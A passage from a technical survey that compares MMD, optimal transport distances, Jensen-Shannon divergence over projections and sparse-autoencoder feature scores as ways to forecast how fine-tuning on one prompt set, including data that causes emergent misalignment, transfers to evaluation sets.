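| Evaluation set | Similarity within the set | Similarity to A | Squared MMD from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten training topics | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| One new topic | 0.80 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Ten new topics | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |

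By MMD, the set with ten new topics is by far the closest to A, although none of its prompts resembles anything in the training data. Average similarity to A ranks the sets more sensibly. It also works for single prompts, whose MMD from A depends only on this average. Computing MMD already involves calculating the average, so a forecaster should look at it separately.

### Choosing the width and preparing the activations

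Gretton and colleagues set the kernel width to the median distance between activations in the two samples combined, as a compromise between very narrow and very wide kernels. The unbiased estimate goes to zero at both extremes, because no activation resembles any other under a very narrow kernel and all of them look the same under a very wide one.

Computing the median separately for each comparison causes a problem when a forecaster ranks several evaluation sets. In the two-cluster example, the median distance is 3 for A and B together but 6 for A and C, so the two MMDs use different kernels. Pooling all three sets gives a single width of 3.16 and squared MMDs of 0.31 and 0.06.

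With a median width, multiplying all activations by a constant leaves the MMD unchanged. This helps when comparing layers, but not when activation lengths vary within a layer. In Li and colleagues' Gemma model, a Gaussian kernel would mostly compare lengths, as Euclidean distance did. Scaling every activation to length 1 first prevents this, but the forecaster then has to recompute the median.

Another option is to combine several kernels, for example with widths of half, one and two times the median. The squared MMD of a weighted sum of kernels is the weighted sum of their squared MMDs, so narrow kernels can dominate the result. In the two-cluster example, equal weights on widths 2 and 100 give 0.43 for B and 0.06 for C, which are half the values for width 2 alone, to two decimal places. Statisticians have methods for choosing the weights that best distinguish two samples, but those weights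 may not be the best for predicting transfer.

Sample sizes matter because the bias depends on them. If two sets come from the same distribution, the biased estimate averages

$$(1 - \kappa)\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is the average similarity between different prompts. With 1,000 training prompts and $\kappa = 0.61$, this is about 0.008 for an evaluation set of 50 prompts and 0.001 for one of 500. The smaller set looks seven times as far away for no reason except its size. Using the unbiased estimator, or drawing equally many prompts from each set, avoids this.

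### What happens in thousands of dimensions

Distances between points can vary much less, relative to their average, in 4,096 dimensions than in two. The squared distance between two activations is a sum of 4,096 squared differences, and if these are independent and similar in size, their fluctuations mostly cancel. For a Gaussian cloud with equal spread in every direction, the distance between two random points typically differs from the average by about 1%. If the kernel width is set to the median distance, nearly all the kernel similarities then lie between 0.59 and 0.63.

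Over such a narrow range, the Gaussian kernel is almost linear in squared distance, as it is when the width is very large, so MMD loses much of its sensitivity to shape. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, prove a version of this for energy distance, a close relative of MMD that uses plain distances and needs no width. As the dimension grows with the sample size fixed, energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. It would then not distinguish two prompt sets with the same centroid and total variance, even if one varied mainly in topic and the other mainly in tone.

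More data restores some of this sensitivity. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows that MMD detects only means and total variance if the number of samples grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension, and mainly means and covariances if it grows more slowly than $d^{3/2}$. For 4,096 dimensions, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64 and $d^{3/2}$ is about 262,000. The results concern growth rates and don't give exact cutoffs, but they suggest that with a few thousand prompts, MMD will detect little beyond what centroids and covariances already show. The proofs also assume that the variance isn't concentrated in a few directions, which may be false for real activations.

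Even a difference in means becomes harder to detect as dimensions are added. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, trace a common misunderstanding to the fact that the error in estimating MMD does not grow with dimension. The true MMD shrinks, however. For two Gaussian clouds a fixed distance apart, the squared MMD with a median width falls in proportion to $1/d$, and with a much narrower kernel it falls exponentially. If each set has $n$ prompts, the clouds have standard deviation $s$ in every direction, and their centroids are $\delta$ apart, the ratio of the squared MMD to its sampling noise is about

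$$\frac{n\,\delta^2}{s^2\sqrt{8d}}$$

For a gap of one standard deviation, this gives:

| Dimensions | 100 prompts per set | 1,000 prompts per set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 112 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 4,096 | 0.55 | 5.5 |

With 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the signal is smaller than the noise. The estimates for several evaluation sets would all be near zero, some negative, and their ranking would change with each new draw of prompts.

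The linear kernel has the same ratio, so the Gaussian kernel is no worse at detecting a difference in means. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, prove this more generally and find that any width well above the median works equally well for that purpose. In simulations with Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, however, Reddi and colleagues got more power from widths larger than the median.

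High dimension is less of a problem when the difference extends across many coordinates, because $\delta^2$ then grows with $d$. This probably explains some early successes, such as Gretton and colleagues' comparison of gene activity in healthy and tumor tissue, which used samples of 25 with 12,600 measurements each. Their resampling test with MMD missed the difference in 1% of trials, while a multivariate t-test missed it every time. Language-model activations may also be easier than the equal-spread case, since Ying and colleagues found an effective dimensionality below 100 in their data. Projecting onto the top principal components before computing MMD would exploit this, but it could discard a centroid difference in a low-variance direction.

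### The permutation test

A squared MMD of 0.003 means nothing on its own. The permutation test compares it with the values that chance would produce if both prompt sets came from the same distribution:

1. Compute the MMD between A and B.
2. Pool all the prompts, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
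5. Find the share of shuffled values at least as large as the original. This is the p-value.

In the two-cluster example, there are three ways to split the four activations in A and C into pairs. At width 2, the squared MMD is 0.119 for the real split and 0.116 and 1.86 for the other two. Two of the three values are at least 0.119, so the p-value is 2/3. With so few prompts, the test can't give a p-value below 1/3.

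The shuffled values provide a noise floor, but the p-value does not predict transfer, because it depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the difference. With 100,000 prompts per set in 4,096 dimensions, a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation produces a ratio of 5.5, which is highly significant. A consistent difference in punctuation might be enough to produce such a gap, and there is no reason to expect it to stop harmful behavior from spreading. A large p-value does not show that behavior will transfer, either. The correct-answer and incorrect-answer datasets of Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had very different effects, although the MMD between their prompt activations is zero.

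### MMD as a training loss

Domain adaptation researchers have mostly used MMD as something to reduce during training. They have labeled data from a source domain and unlabeled data from a target domain, and they train a network to classify the source correctly while making the two sets of activations hard to distinguish:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss on labeled data} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \text{MMD}^2(\text{source}_\ell, \text{target}_\ell)$$

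Here $\ell$ runs over the chosen layers and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the MMD term. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, applied this to AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers. They froze the first three layers, fine-tuned the next two as usual, and added the MMD term for the last three, whose features are the most specific to the original task. They used a mixture of kernels and, to save time, estimated MMD from non-overlapping groups of two source and two target images instead of all pairs. The method gave the best results at the time on standard image benchmarks.

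Such results are weak evidence that MMD can forecast transfer, because they show only that changing a network to reduce MMD can lower its errors on one target domain. A forecaster leaves the activations unchanged and needs to know whether results change more on evaluation sets with a smaller MMD. Reducing MMD can even increase errors, as in Zhao and colleagues' example with reversed labels. Some later methods address this by matching each class separately. Liu and colleagues describe one that guesses the missing target labels by clustering, then reduces the discrepancy within each class and increases it between classes.

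The reported gains may also be too large. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, point out that most papers in this field choose which version of a trained model to report by its accuracy on labeled target data, even though the method is supposed to work without target labels. Training settings can change accuracy dramatically, so access to those labels is a considerable advantage.

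Even with some labeled target data for tuning, the gain from MMD can be small. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2020), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits*, trained a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews in one category (films, clothing or baby products) and tested it on another. Average accuracy over the six combinations was 70.08% without any distance term. Adding MMD raised it to 70.42%, compared with 70.37% for Euclidean distance between centroids and 70.48% for cosine distance. Using a Gaussian kernel to compare more than the centroids therefore gave no clear benefit here.

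Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin (2017), in *Knowledge Adaptation*, used MMD in a way closer to forecasting. They had models trained on three kinds of Amazon product review and wanted to classify a fourth kind without labels. They trained a new model to imitate the combined predictions of the three, giving more weight to those whose training reviews had a smaller MMD from the target reviews. This weighting lowered accuracy for all four targets, by 0.1 points for books, 0.7 for DVDs, 2.9 for electronics and 2.6 for kitchen products. It should have raised accuracy if MMD were a good guide to which model would transfer best.

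## Optimal transport distances

An optimal transport distance is the smallest average distance the activations in one prompt set must move to match those in another. Unlike MMD with a Gaussian kernel, it keeps growing as the sets move apart. If C in the two-cluster example shifted another thousand units to the left, its squared MMD from A would level off at about 1, while its transport distance would rise from 1 to 1,001.

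To compute the distance, give each of the $m$ prompts in A a weight of $1/m$ and each of the $n$ prompts in B a weight of $1/n$. A transport plan lists the weight $\pi_{ij}$ that goes from activation $a_i$ to activation $b_j$. It has to use up all the weight in A and supply exactly the weight that each activation in B needs. The Wasserstein-1 and Wasserstein-2 distances come from the cheapest plan:

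$$W_1 = \min_\pi \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij} \lVert a_i - b_j \rVert \qquad\qquad W_2 = \sqrt{\min_\pi \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij} \lVert a_i - b_j \rVert^2}$$

In the two-cluster example, A has activations (4, 3) and (4, −3), and all of B's weight is at (4, 0). Both of A's activations have to move 3 units to reach B, so $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both 3. C has activations (3, 3) and (3, −3). Moving each of A's activations left to C takes 1 unit, while pairing each with the opposite activation in C would take 6.08, so both distances from A to C are 1. C is therefore closer to A than B is, which agrees with the Gaussian learner of width 2, which changed C more than B, but disagrees with the linear learner.

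$W_1$ and $W_2$ differ when some activations move much farther than others. If the activations for 1% of the prompts move 100 units and the rest stay in place, $W_1$ is 1 but $W_2$ is 10. A few prompts with unusually long activations can therefore dominate $W_2$.

$W_1$ can also be defined as the largest possible gap between a function's average on A and its average on B, among functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, point out that linear functions alone give the distance between centroids, while nonlinear functions also capture differences in spread and shape. If training changes the output on each prompt by an amount that varies by at most $L$ per unit of distance between activations, then the average changes on A and B can differ by at most $L \times W_1$.

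For the linear learner in the two-cluster example, the average change on A is $r$ and $L$ is 0.25$r$. The average change on B must therefore be within 0.75$r$ of the change on A, and the average change on C must be within 0.25$r$ of it. The actual changes are $r$ on B and 0.75$r$ on C, so the limit is exact for C but far too loose for B. For a language model, $L$ is unknown before training, so a forecaster can't calculate the limit.

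### The mean part and the shape part

Squared $W_2$ splits exactly into a part due to the centroids and a part due to everything else. Write each activation as its set's centroid plus a deviation, $a = \mu_A + \tilde a$ and $b = \mu_B + \tilde b$. Then

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + 2(\mu_A - \mu_B) \cdot (\tilde a - \tilde b) + \lVert \tilde a - \tilde b \rVert^2$$

Every plan uses all the weight in both sets, and the deviations in each set average to zero, so the middle term averages to zero under every plan. The first term is the same for every plan. The cheapest plan is therefore the one that best matches the deviations:

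$$W_2^2(A, B) = \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + W_2^2(\tilde A, \tilde B)$$

where $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$ are the two sets after subtracting their centroids.

| Pair | Squared $W_2$ | Mean part | Shape part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reporting both parts takes almost no extra computation and shows whether transport distance adds anything to centroid distance. The identity requires squared distances, so it doesn't apply to $W_1$, for which the distance between centroids is only a lower bound.

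The mean part can be large. *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (Quemy, 2026) tracked tokens from layer to layer in Pythia-160m, a small language model with 12 layers, and split the transport cost of each move into a shift common to all tokens and a remainder. The common shift's transport cost was 1.5 to 2.5 times the remainder's at most layers, and 84 times at the last layer. The paper compared the same tokens at successive layers, so the proportions could be different for two prompt sets compared at one layer.

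### Single prompts and narrow evaluation sets

For a single prompt with activation $h'$, there is only one possible plan, because all the weight in A has to go to $h'$. Its cost is the average squared distance from $h'$ to the training activations, which the same algebra turns into

$$W_2^2(h', A) = \lVert h' - \mu_A \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr} C_A$$

The last term, the total variance of A, is the same for every evaluation prompt, so $W_2$ ranks single prompts exactly as Euclidean distance to the centroid does. Computing $W_2$ for the 822 chat prompts that Li and colleagues used would add nothing. It is informative only when the forecaster compares two sets.

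$W_1$ is a partial exception because it averages the distances without squaring them. A prompt at (5, 0) is closer to A's centroid than a prompt at (4, 3) is (1 unit versus 3), but its $W_1$ distance from A is larger (3.16 versus 3). In thousands of dimensions, leaving the distances unsquared may make little difference, because the distances from one prompt to all the training prompts tend to be nearly equal.

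The requirement to move all the weight also affects narrow evaluation sets. Suppose A covers ten topics equally, prompts on the same topic have identical activations, and prompts on different topics have activations 10 units apart.

| Evaluation set | $W_1$ from A | Average distance to the nearest training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten training topics | 9 | 0 |
| One new topic | 10 | 10 |
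| Ten new topics | 10 | 10 |

Transport distance avoids MMD's mistake of putting the ten new topics closest, but it barely distinguishes an evaluation topic that is in the training data from a new one. Nine tenths of A's weight must move to the single evaluation topic, even though every evaluation prompt already has a match in A. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) shows the same effect in real text. It increased the share of a 1,000-example set that came from a larger dataset, and the transport distance between the two was still 0.685 when all 1,000 examples came from the larger one. For forecasting, the distance from each evaluation prompt to its nearest training prompts is a useful check on $W_1$ and $W_2$.

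### Faster approximations

The time needed to compute exact optimal transport between two sets of $n$ activations grows as $n^3 \log n$, and the memory grows as $n^2$ (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*). With 10,000 prompts per set, the computation takes about 1,300 times as long as with 1,000. There are three common shortcuts.

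**The Gaussian formula.** If both sets have Gaussian distributions, the distance depends only on their centroids and covariance matrices:

$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\Big(C_A + C_B - 2\big(C_A^{1/2} C_B\, C_A^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

For other distributions, the formula gives a lower bound on the true value. It happens to be exact for both pairs in the two-cluster example, but it can completely miss a difference in shape. For example, a set of eight activations with one at (4, 6), one at (4, −6) and six at (4, 0) has the same centroid and covariance as A, so the formula gives 0, although every activation has to move 3 units to match A.

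Computing the matrix square roots takes time proportional to $d^3$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, regardless of the number of prompts. Sampling noise raises the result. Researchers who evaluate image generators apply this formula to image features and call it FID, and *MSW* (2026) gives FID's bias as proportional to $1/n$.

**Entropic transport** adds a penalty, with strength $\varepsilon$, for plans that differ from spreading each activation's weight over the whole other set. The Sinkhorn algorithm then finds the best plan quickly. It starts with a table of $e^{-\text{cost}/\varepsilon}$ values and alternately rescales the rows and columns until both have the right totals. Its running time grows roughly with $n^2$.

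The penalty raises the result by up to $\varepsilon \log n$, or 6.9$\varepsilon$ for 1,000 activations per set, so even the distance from a set to itself is above zero. With squared distances and $\varepsilon = 10$, A is 6.66 from itself. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of each set's distance from itself:

$$\text{SD}_\varepsilon(A, B) = \text{OT}_\varepsilon(A, B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{OT}_\varepsilon(A, A) - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{OT}_\varepsilon(B, B)$$

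| $\varepsilon$ | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 9.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 8.65 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.67 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1 |

As $\varepsilon$ grows, the plan spreads all weight evenly and the divergence approaches the squared distance between centroids. A forecaster who sets $\varepsilon$ too high would therefore get roughly the same information as centroid distance, but with more computation. The threshold depends on the size of the squared distances between activations, so the same $\varepsilon$ can behave very differently at two layers with different activation lengths.

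**Sliced transport.** In one dimension, the optimal plan sorts both sets and matches their values in order. Sliced transport projects both sets onto a random direction, sorts the projections, computes the squared distance, and averages over many directions. Each direction takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for sorting and $nd$ for projecting. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of directions, and Nguyen and colleagues used between 10,000 and 500,000 directions in most of their transfer experiments.

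In the two-cluster example, the sliced squared distances are 4.5 for A and B and 0.5 for A and C. Multiplying by the number of dimensions, 2, recovers the exact values of 9 and 1. In general, the rescaled sliced value is a lower bound on the exact squared distance. For example, moving (1, 0) and (−1, 0) onto (0, 1) and (0, −1) has a squared distance of 2, but the rescaled sliced value is 0.73. It underestimates only the shape part, because averaging over directions and rescaling recovers the mean part exactly.

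### Why the estimate converges slowly

The distance computed between two random samples from the same source is positive because their activations never coincide, even though the true distance is zero. This error shrinks very slowly in high dimension, roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ prompts in $d$ dimensions, so halving it in 16 dimensions takes about 65,000 times as many prompts.

This is because high-dimensional points have no close neighbors. In a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, two random points are about 90.5 apart. The nearest of 1,000 points is about 88 away, and the nearest of a million is about 86 away, so even the best transport plan has to move almost every activation nearly as far as a random plan would. In 100 dimensions, which is closer to the effective dimensionality that Ying and colleagues found, the nearest of 1,000 points is about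 11 away, compared with about 14 for a random point.

Nearly all of this error is in the shape part, so the information that transport adds to centroids is also the hardest to estimate. With 1,000 prompts per set in the 4,096-dimensional cloud, sampling noise adds about 8 to the mean part of the squared distance and more than 7,000 to the shape part. A real gap of 10 between centroids adds 100, which is obvious in the mean part but changes the total by little more than 1%.

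Chen and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions to math problems using the last-layer activations of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. They took the activations in spans of 100 tokens and measured the distance from each span to the closest one in a solution with the opposite outcome. The average distance was about 0.67 in the first quarter of the positions and 0.75 in the last quarter. Their theory assumes that correct and incorrect solutions start out with the same distribution of activations. If that is right, almost nine tenths of the later distance is sampling noise.

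The increase was small, but the distance tended to be larger where the model's chance of completing the solution correctly was lower, with a Spearman correlation of −0.96 between averages at each position. Within individual solutions, where the chance of success changed noticeably from one position to the next, that change had a correlation of −0.42 with the change in distance. Again, averages correlated more strongly than single measurements.

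### Measuring the noise floor

Quemy measured the noise floor for the Pythia layers by comparing two independent samples of 4,000 tokens from the same layer, matching the sample size of the real comparison. Quemy used the top 16 principal components, subtracted the floor from the measured transport cost, and reported a layer as unresolvable if the floor was more than 30% of that cost. After removing the common shift, only 4 of the 12 layers in Pythia-160m were resolvable. In the worst case, the floor was 2.9 times as large as the movement it obscured. Quemy puts the precision at 10% to 15% even for the resolvable layers.

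Projecting onto 16 dimensions made those four results possible but discarded much of the signal. The projection kept between 16% and 83% of the token-specific movement, depending on the layer.

Shuffling gives an alternative floor. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark for randomness in language-model outputs, computes $W_1$ for 999 random shuffles of two samples of numbers, as in the permutation test for MMD, and reports

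$$Z = \frac{W_1 - \text{average shuffled } W_1}{\text{standard deviation of shuffled } W_1}$$

A $Z$ near zero means the two samples differ no more than expected by chance. Like a p-value, $Z$ depends on the sample size. It grows with larger samples, so the subtracted distance is better for ranking evaluation sets. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) shows that a permutation test with the sliced distance keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size.

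In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) used a shuffled baseline on text from language models. They collected 150 answers to each of 200 factual questions from ten models and turned each answer into a vector with a separate sentence encoder. For each question, they listed the distances between pairs of correct answers and between pairs of hallucinated answers, then computed the Wasserstein distance between the two lists. For the Qwen model they show in detail, this distance was well above the shuffled values for most questions. Reducing each set to a list of pairwise distances makes the problem one-dimensional and avoids the slow convergence, but it ignores where the sets lie, so A and C in the two-cluster example would have a distance of 0.

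### Adding class labels to the cost

Optimal transport has a history as a predictor of transfer between classification datasets. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, introduced the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which compares labeled examples instead of inputs alone. The difficulty is that two datasets may have unrelated labels, such as "sports" in one and "positive review" in the other. They represent each label by the distribution of the inputs that carry it, and define the squared cost of moving example $(x, y)$ to $(x', y')$ as

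$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + W_2^2(\alpha_y, \alpha_{y'})$$

where $\alpha_y$ is the distribution of inputs with label $y$. To save time, they usually compute the second term with the Gaussian formula.

For example, suppose two datasets both consist of the four corners of a square with sides of length 2. One labels them top or bottom, and the other labels them left or right. The inputs are identical, so ordinary transport gives a distance of 0. But every top or bottom label is 2 units from every left or right label, so the OTDD is 2.

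In the image experiments, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi used MNIST (handwritten digits) and four similar datasets. They trained a small network on one dataset, fine-tuned its top layers on another, and measured how much this reduced errors compared with training on the second dataset alone. Closer datasets gave significantly better transfer. The dataset closest to MNIST was a set of handwritten letters rather than the other set of digits, and the letters were also the best source for MNIST. Cropping the MNIST images brought them closer to the other digits and improved transfer, while most rotations moved them further away and made transfer worse.

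For text, they used seven classification datasets of news, encyclopedia entries, reviews and questions. They embedded every text with BERT, an early language model, and then fine-tuned BERT on one dataset, followed by only 100 examples per class from another. Distance again correlated strongly with transfer. In many cases, training on the first dataset made BERT much worse at the second task, so the distance partly predicted the harm from a poorly chosen source.

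Nguyen and colleagues tested the OTDD again alongside their own sliced version, which reduces each example to one number by combining a projection of the input with summary statistics of its label's distribution. On the handwriting datasets, both had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with the accuracy lost by transferring instead of training on the full target dataset. On the seven text datasets, both had a Pearson correlation of 0.48, equivalent to 23% of the variance. The relationship was stronger on altered versions of one image dataset, where the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.70 for the OTDD and −0.74 for the sliced version. In *RADAR*, Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026) later found that the sliced version predicted transfer worse than plain centroid distance in all four of their text settings.

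Another limitation of the OTDD is that it identifies a label only by its inputs, so swapping the names of two labels does not change the distance. A dataset that marks safe requests "answer" and dangerous ones "refuse" is at distance 0 from one that does the reverse. This is harmless if a classifier learns a new set of labels for each task, as in these experiments, but the two datasets would train a chat model to behave in opposite ways.

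### Replacing labels with free-form responses

The datasets that cause emergent misalignment pair each prompt with a written response instead of a class label. One solution is to embed the prompt and response together. *OTROPE* (2026), which uses existing labeled examples to estimate how well a language model will perform, defines its transport cost between prompt-response pairs this way.

Another solution keeps the two terms of the OTDD but replaces the inputs that share a label with the activations at the tokens of one response. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) represents each text as a cloud of these activations. To compare two collections of texts, it projects every cloud onto a random direction and sorts the values, which turns each text into a curve. It then projects the curves onto single numbers and sorts again. Averaging over tokens would be simpler, but it couldn't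 distinguish a text with token activations (0, 0) and (4, 0) from one with both at (2, 0). SOL detected random replacements near the start of a text that a standard score based on the last token missed.

Kornhardt and colleagues designed SOL to evaluate text generators. For training transfer, a similar cost for moving one prompt-response pair to another would be

$$\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 + \lambda\, W_2^2(R, R')$$

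where $h$ and $h'$ are the prompt activations, $R$ and $R'$ are the clouds for the two responses, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the responses. Unlike distances based on prompts alone, this would separate the correct-answer and incorrect-answer datasets of Wang and colleagues at OpenAI.

A distance that combines prompts and responses could still produce the wrong forecast. It needs responses to the evaluation prompts, and before training the only ones available are the model's own. If these are mostly correct, the dataset of correct answers will be closer to the evaluation set than the dataset of incorrect answers will, which leads to the forecast that training on correct answers changes behavior more. It is safer to keep the two terms separate. The distance between prompts can then indicate where a change will appear, and the distance between the training responses and the model's own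 responses to the same prompts can indicate how much the training would require the model to change.

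## Jensen-Shannon divergence over projections, and domain classifiers

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how little two distributions overlap, regardless of how far apart they are. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between prompt sets A and B, draws a prompt from the chosen set and reveals only its activation. An observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about which set the prompt came from. The JS divergence is the average amount of that uncertainty removed by seeing the activation. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap.

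If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of activations in A and B, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x) \log_2 \frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

For example, if 40% of A and 10% of B fall in one bin of a histogram and the rest fall in another, the JS divergence is 0.09 bits.

Histograms can estimate Jensen-Shannon divergence in one or two dimensions but not in thousands. Splitting each of 4,096 dimensions in half already gives $2^{4096}$ cells. Almost every prompt is alone in its cell, so the estimate comes out near its maximum of 1 bit for any two prompt sets, including two random halves of the same set. A forecaster can avoid this by measuring overlap along a few chosen directions, or by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

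### One direction at a time

For each direction, the forecaster projects both sets onto it, sorts the values into the same bins and computes the JS divergence between the two histograms. The measure is the average of these divergences over all directions.

In the two-cluster example, A has activations (4, 3) and (4, −3), B has (4, 0), and C has (3, 3) and (3, −3). With narrow bins, the results are:

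| Direction | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0 | 1 bit |
| Vertical | 1 bit | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

The ranking therefore depends on the choice of directions. The horizontal axis gives the right ranking for the linear learner, which put all its weight on the first coordinate and changed B more. The Gaussian learner of width 2 changed C more, so the vertical axis gives the right ranking for it. Predicting transfer requires knowing which directions the training will use, and the activations of the two sets don't contain that information.

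Separate histograms also don't capture how coordinates combine. A set with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same histogram on each axis as a set with (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the average divergence is 0 even though the sets share no activations.

JS divergence stops growing once two histograms no longer overlap. If C moved another thousand units to the left, its horizontal divergence from A would still be 1 bit. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) gives a similar example with two parallel lines, whose JS divergence is at its maximum however small the gap between them. JS can therefore rank evaluation sets that partly overlap the training set, but not those that lie entirely outside it.

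### Bins and sample size

The result also depends on the bins. With bins of width 2 and edges at even numbers, the values 3 and 4 fall in different bins, so the divergence between A and C on the horizontal axis is 1 bit. With edges at odd numbers, the two values share a bin and the divergence is 0.

Narrower bins preserve more detail but leave fewer prompts in each. If two sets of $m$ and $n$ prompts come from the same distribution, a histogram with $k$ bins gives an average divergence of about

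$$\frac{k - 1}{8 \ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

provided that most bins contain several prompts. With 20 bins, this is about 0.007 bits for 1,000 prompts per set and 0.07 bits for 100.

Bins can also be set by clustering the data, as in *MAUVE* (2021), a score for comparing machine-written text with human text. It turns each text into a vector, clusters the vectors, and compares how many texts from each source fall in each cluster. This produces usable histograms in high dimensions, but the score depends on the settings. Kornhardt and colleagues found that it varied with the number of texts and clusters even when the language model and dataset stayed the same. With the usual one cluster per ten texts, it was still unstable at 5,000 texts. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) found that smaller samples made machine-written text look closer to human text, probably because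 they produce fewer, broader clusters, which hide differences. A forecaster ranking several evaluation sets should therefore use the same bins and number of prompts for all of them.

### Where the directions come from

Random directions are the easiest to obtain, but they dilute any difference concentrated in one direction. Suppose two sets have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and their centroids are 4 apart. Along the line between the centroids, the JS divergence is 0.91 bits. Along a typical random direction, the gap is 4/64, or 0.06, and the divergence is about 0.0007 bits. With 1,000 prompts per set and 20 bins, the sampling bias is ten times as large as that divergence, and averaging over more directions doesn't remove it. Sliced Wasserstein distance also dilutes the gap between centroids, but multiplying by the number of dimensions restores it.

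Random directions may also have little to do with behavior. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the features a model uses, so pushing activations along it changes the output less than pushing them equally far along a feature.

The principal components of A may not be the directions that matter. In the two-cluster example, the first component is vertical, so projecting onto it would make C look identical to A, and B look completely different from A. Components of real activations may mostly reflect topic or length and, as with subspace overlap, may leave out the difference between the centroids.

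Probe and steering directions have a known connection to some behavior. A forecaster worried about malicious answers could compare A and B along a persona vector for evil, which is available before training. But this covers only behaviors that someone has thought of in advance, and ordinary user questions may hardly differ along a direction that separates evil responses from harmless ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a set of thousands. Each feature gives a direction to compare, so no list of behaviors is required. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable concept, such as a type of equation. Because most features are inactive on most prompts, a histogram of one feature needs little more than two bins, active and inactive. A feature active on 40% of A and 10% of B contributes the 0.09 bits calculated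 earlier. But most features are inactive on nearly all of both sets, so an average over all of them would be close to 0 for every pair, and the forecaster still has to select the relevant ones.

### Estimating which features training will move

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete method for choosing directions before training. Its score uses feature activations instead of JS divergence.

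They first checked whether fine-tuning changes a limited set of features. After they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on LIMO, a set of 817 worked solutions to math problems, 100 of the autoencoder's 28,672 features accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed features to zero quickly reduced the model's math accuracy, while doing the same to random features did not.

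To estimate these features without training, they relied on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The procedure has two steps:

1. Run the untrained model on training questions, with and without two worked solutions from the training set placed before each question. Keep the 100 features whose activations change most.
2. Run the untrained model on questions from the evaluation set, with and without five worked solutions from that set. Measure how much the same 100 features change.

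If $D$ is the set of 100 features and $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on question $x$, the transferability score of evaluation set B is

$$\text{score}(B) = \operatorname*{avg}_{x \in B} \sum_{j \in D} \big(f_j(\text{examples}, x) - f_j(x)\big)^2$$

A simpler version adds up the average activations of the 100 features on B, which requires no worked solutions for the evaluation questions.

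The first step worked well for the Qwen model. Of the 100 features it selected, 57 were among the 100 that fine-tuning on LIMO changed most, whereas a random selection would have matched fewer than one. The overlap was 62 for a coding dataset and 57 for a health dataset. The overlap was much lower for the raw coordinates of the activations, where the changes are more spread out.

They then correlated the scores with the size of the change in accuracy on different subjects in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 14 subjects. These are the Pearson correlations after training on LIMO:

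| Model | Average activations | Change with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.77 |

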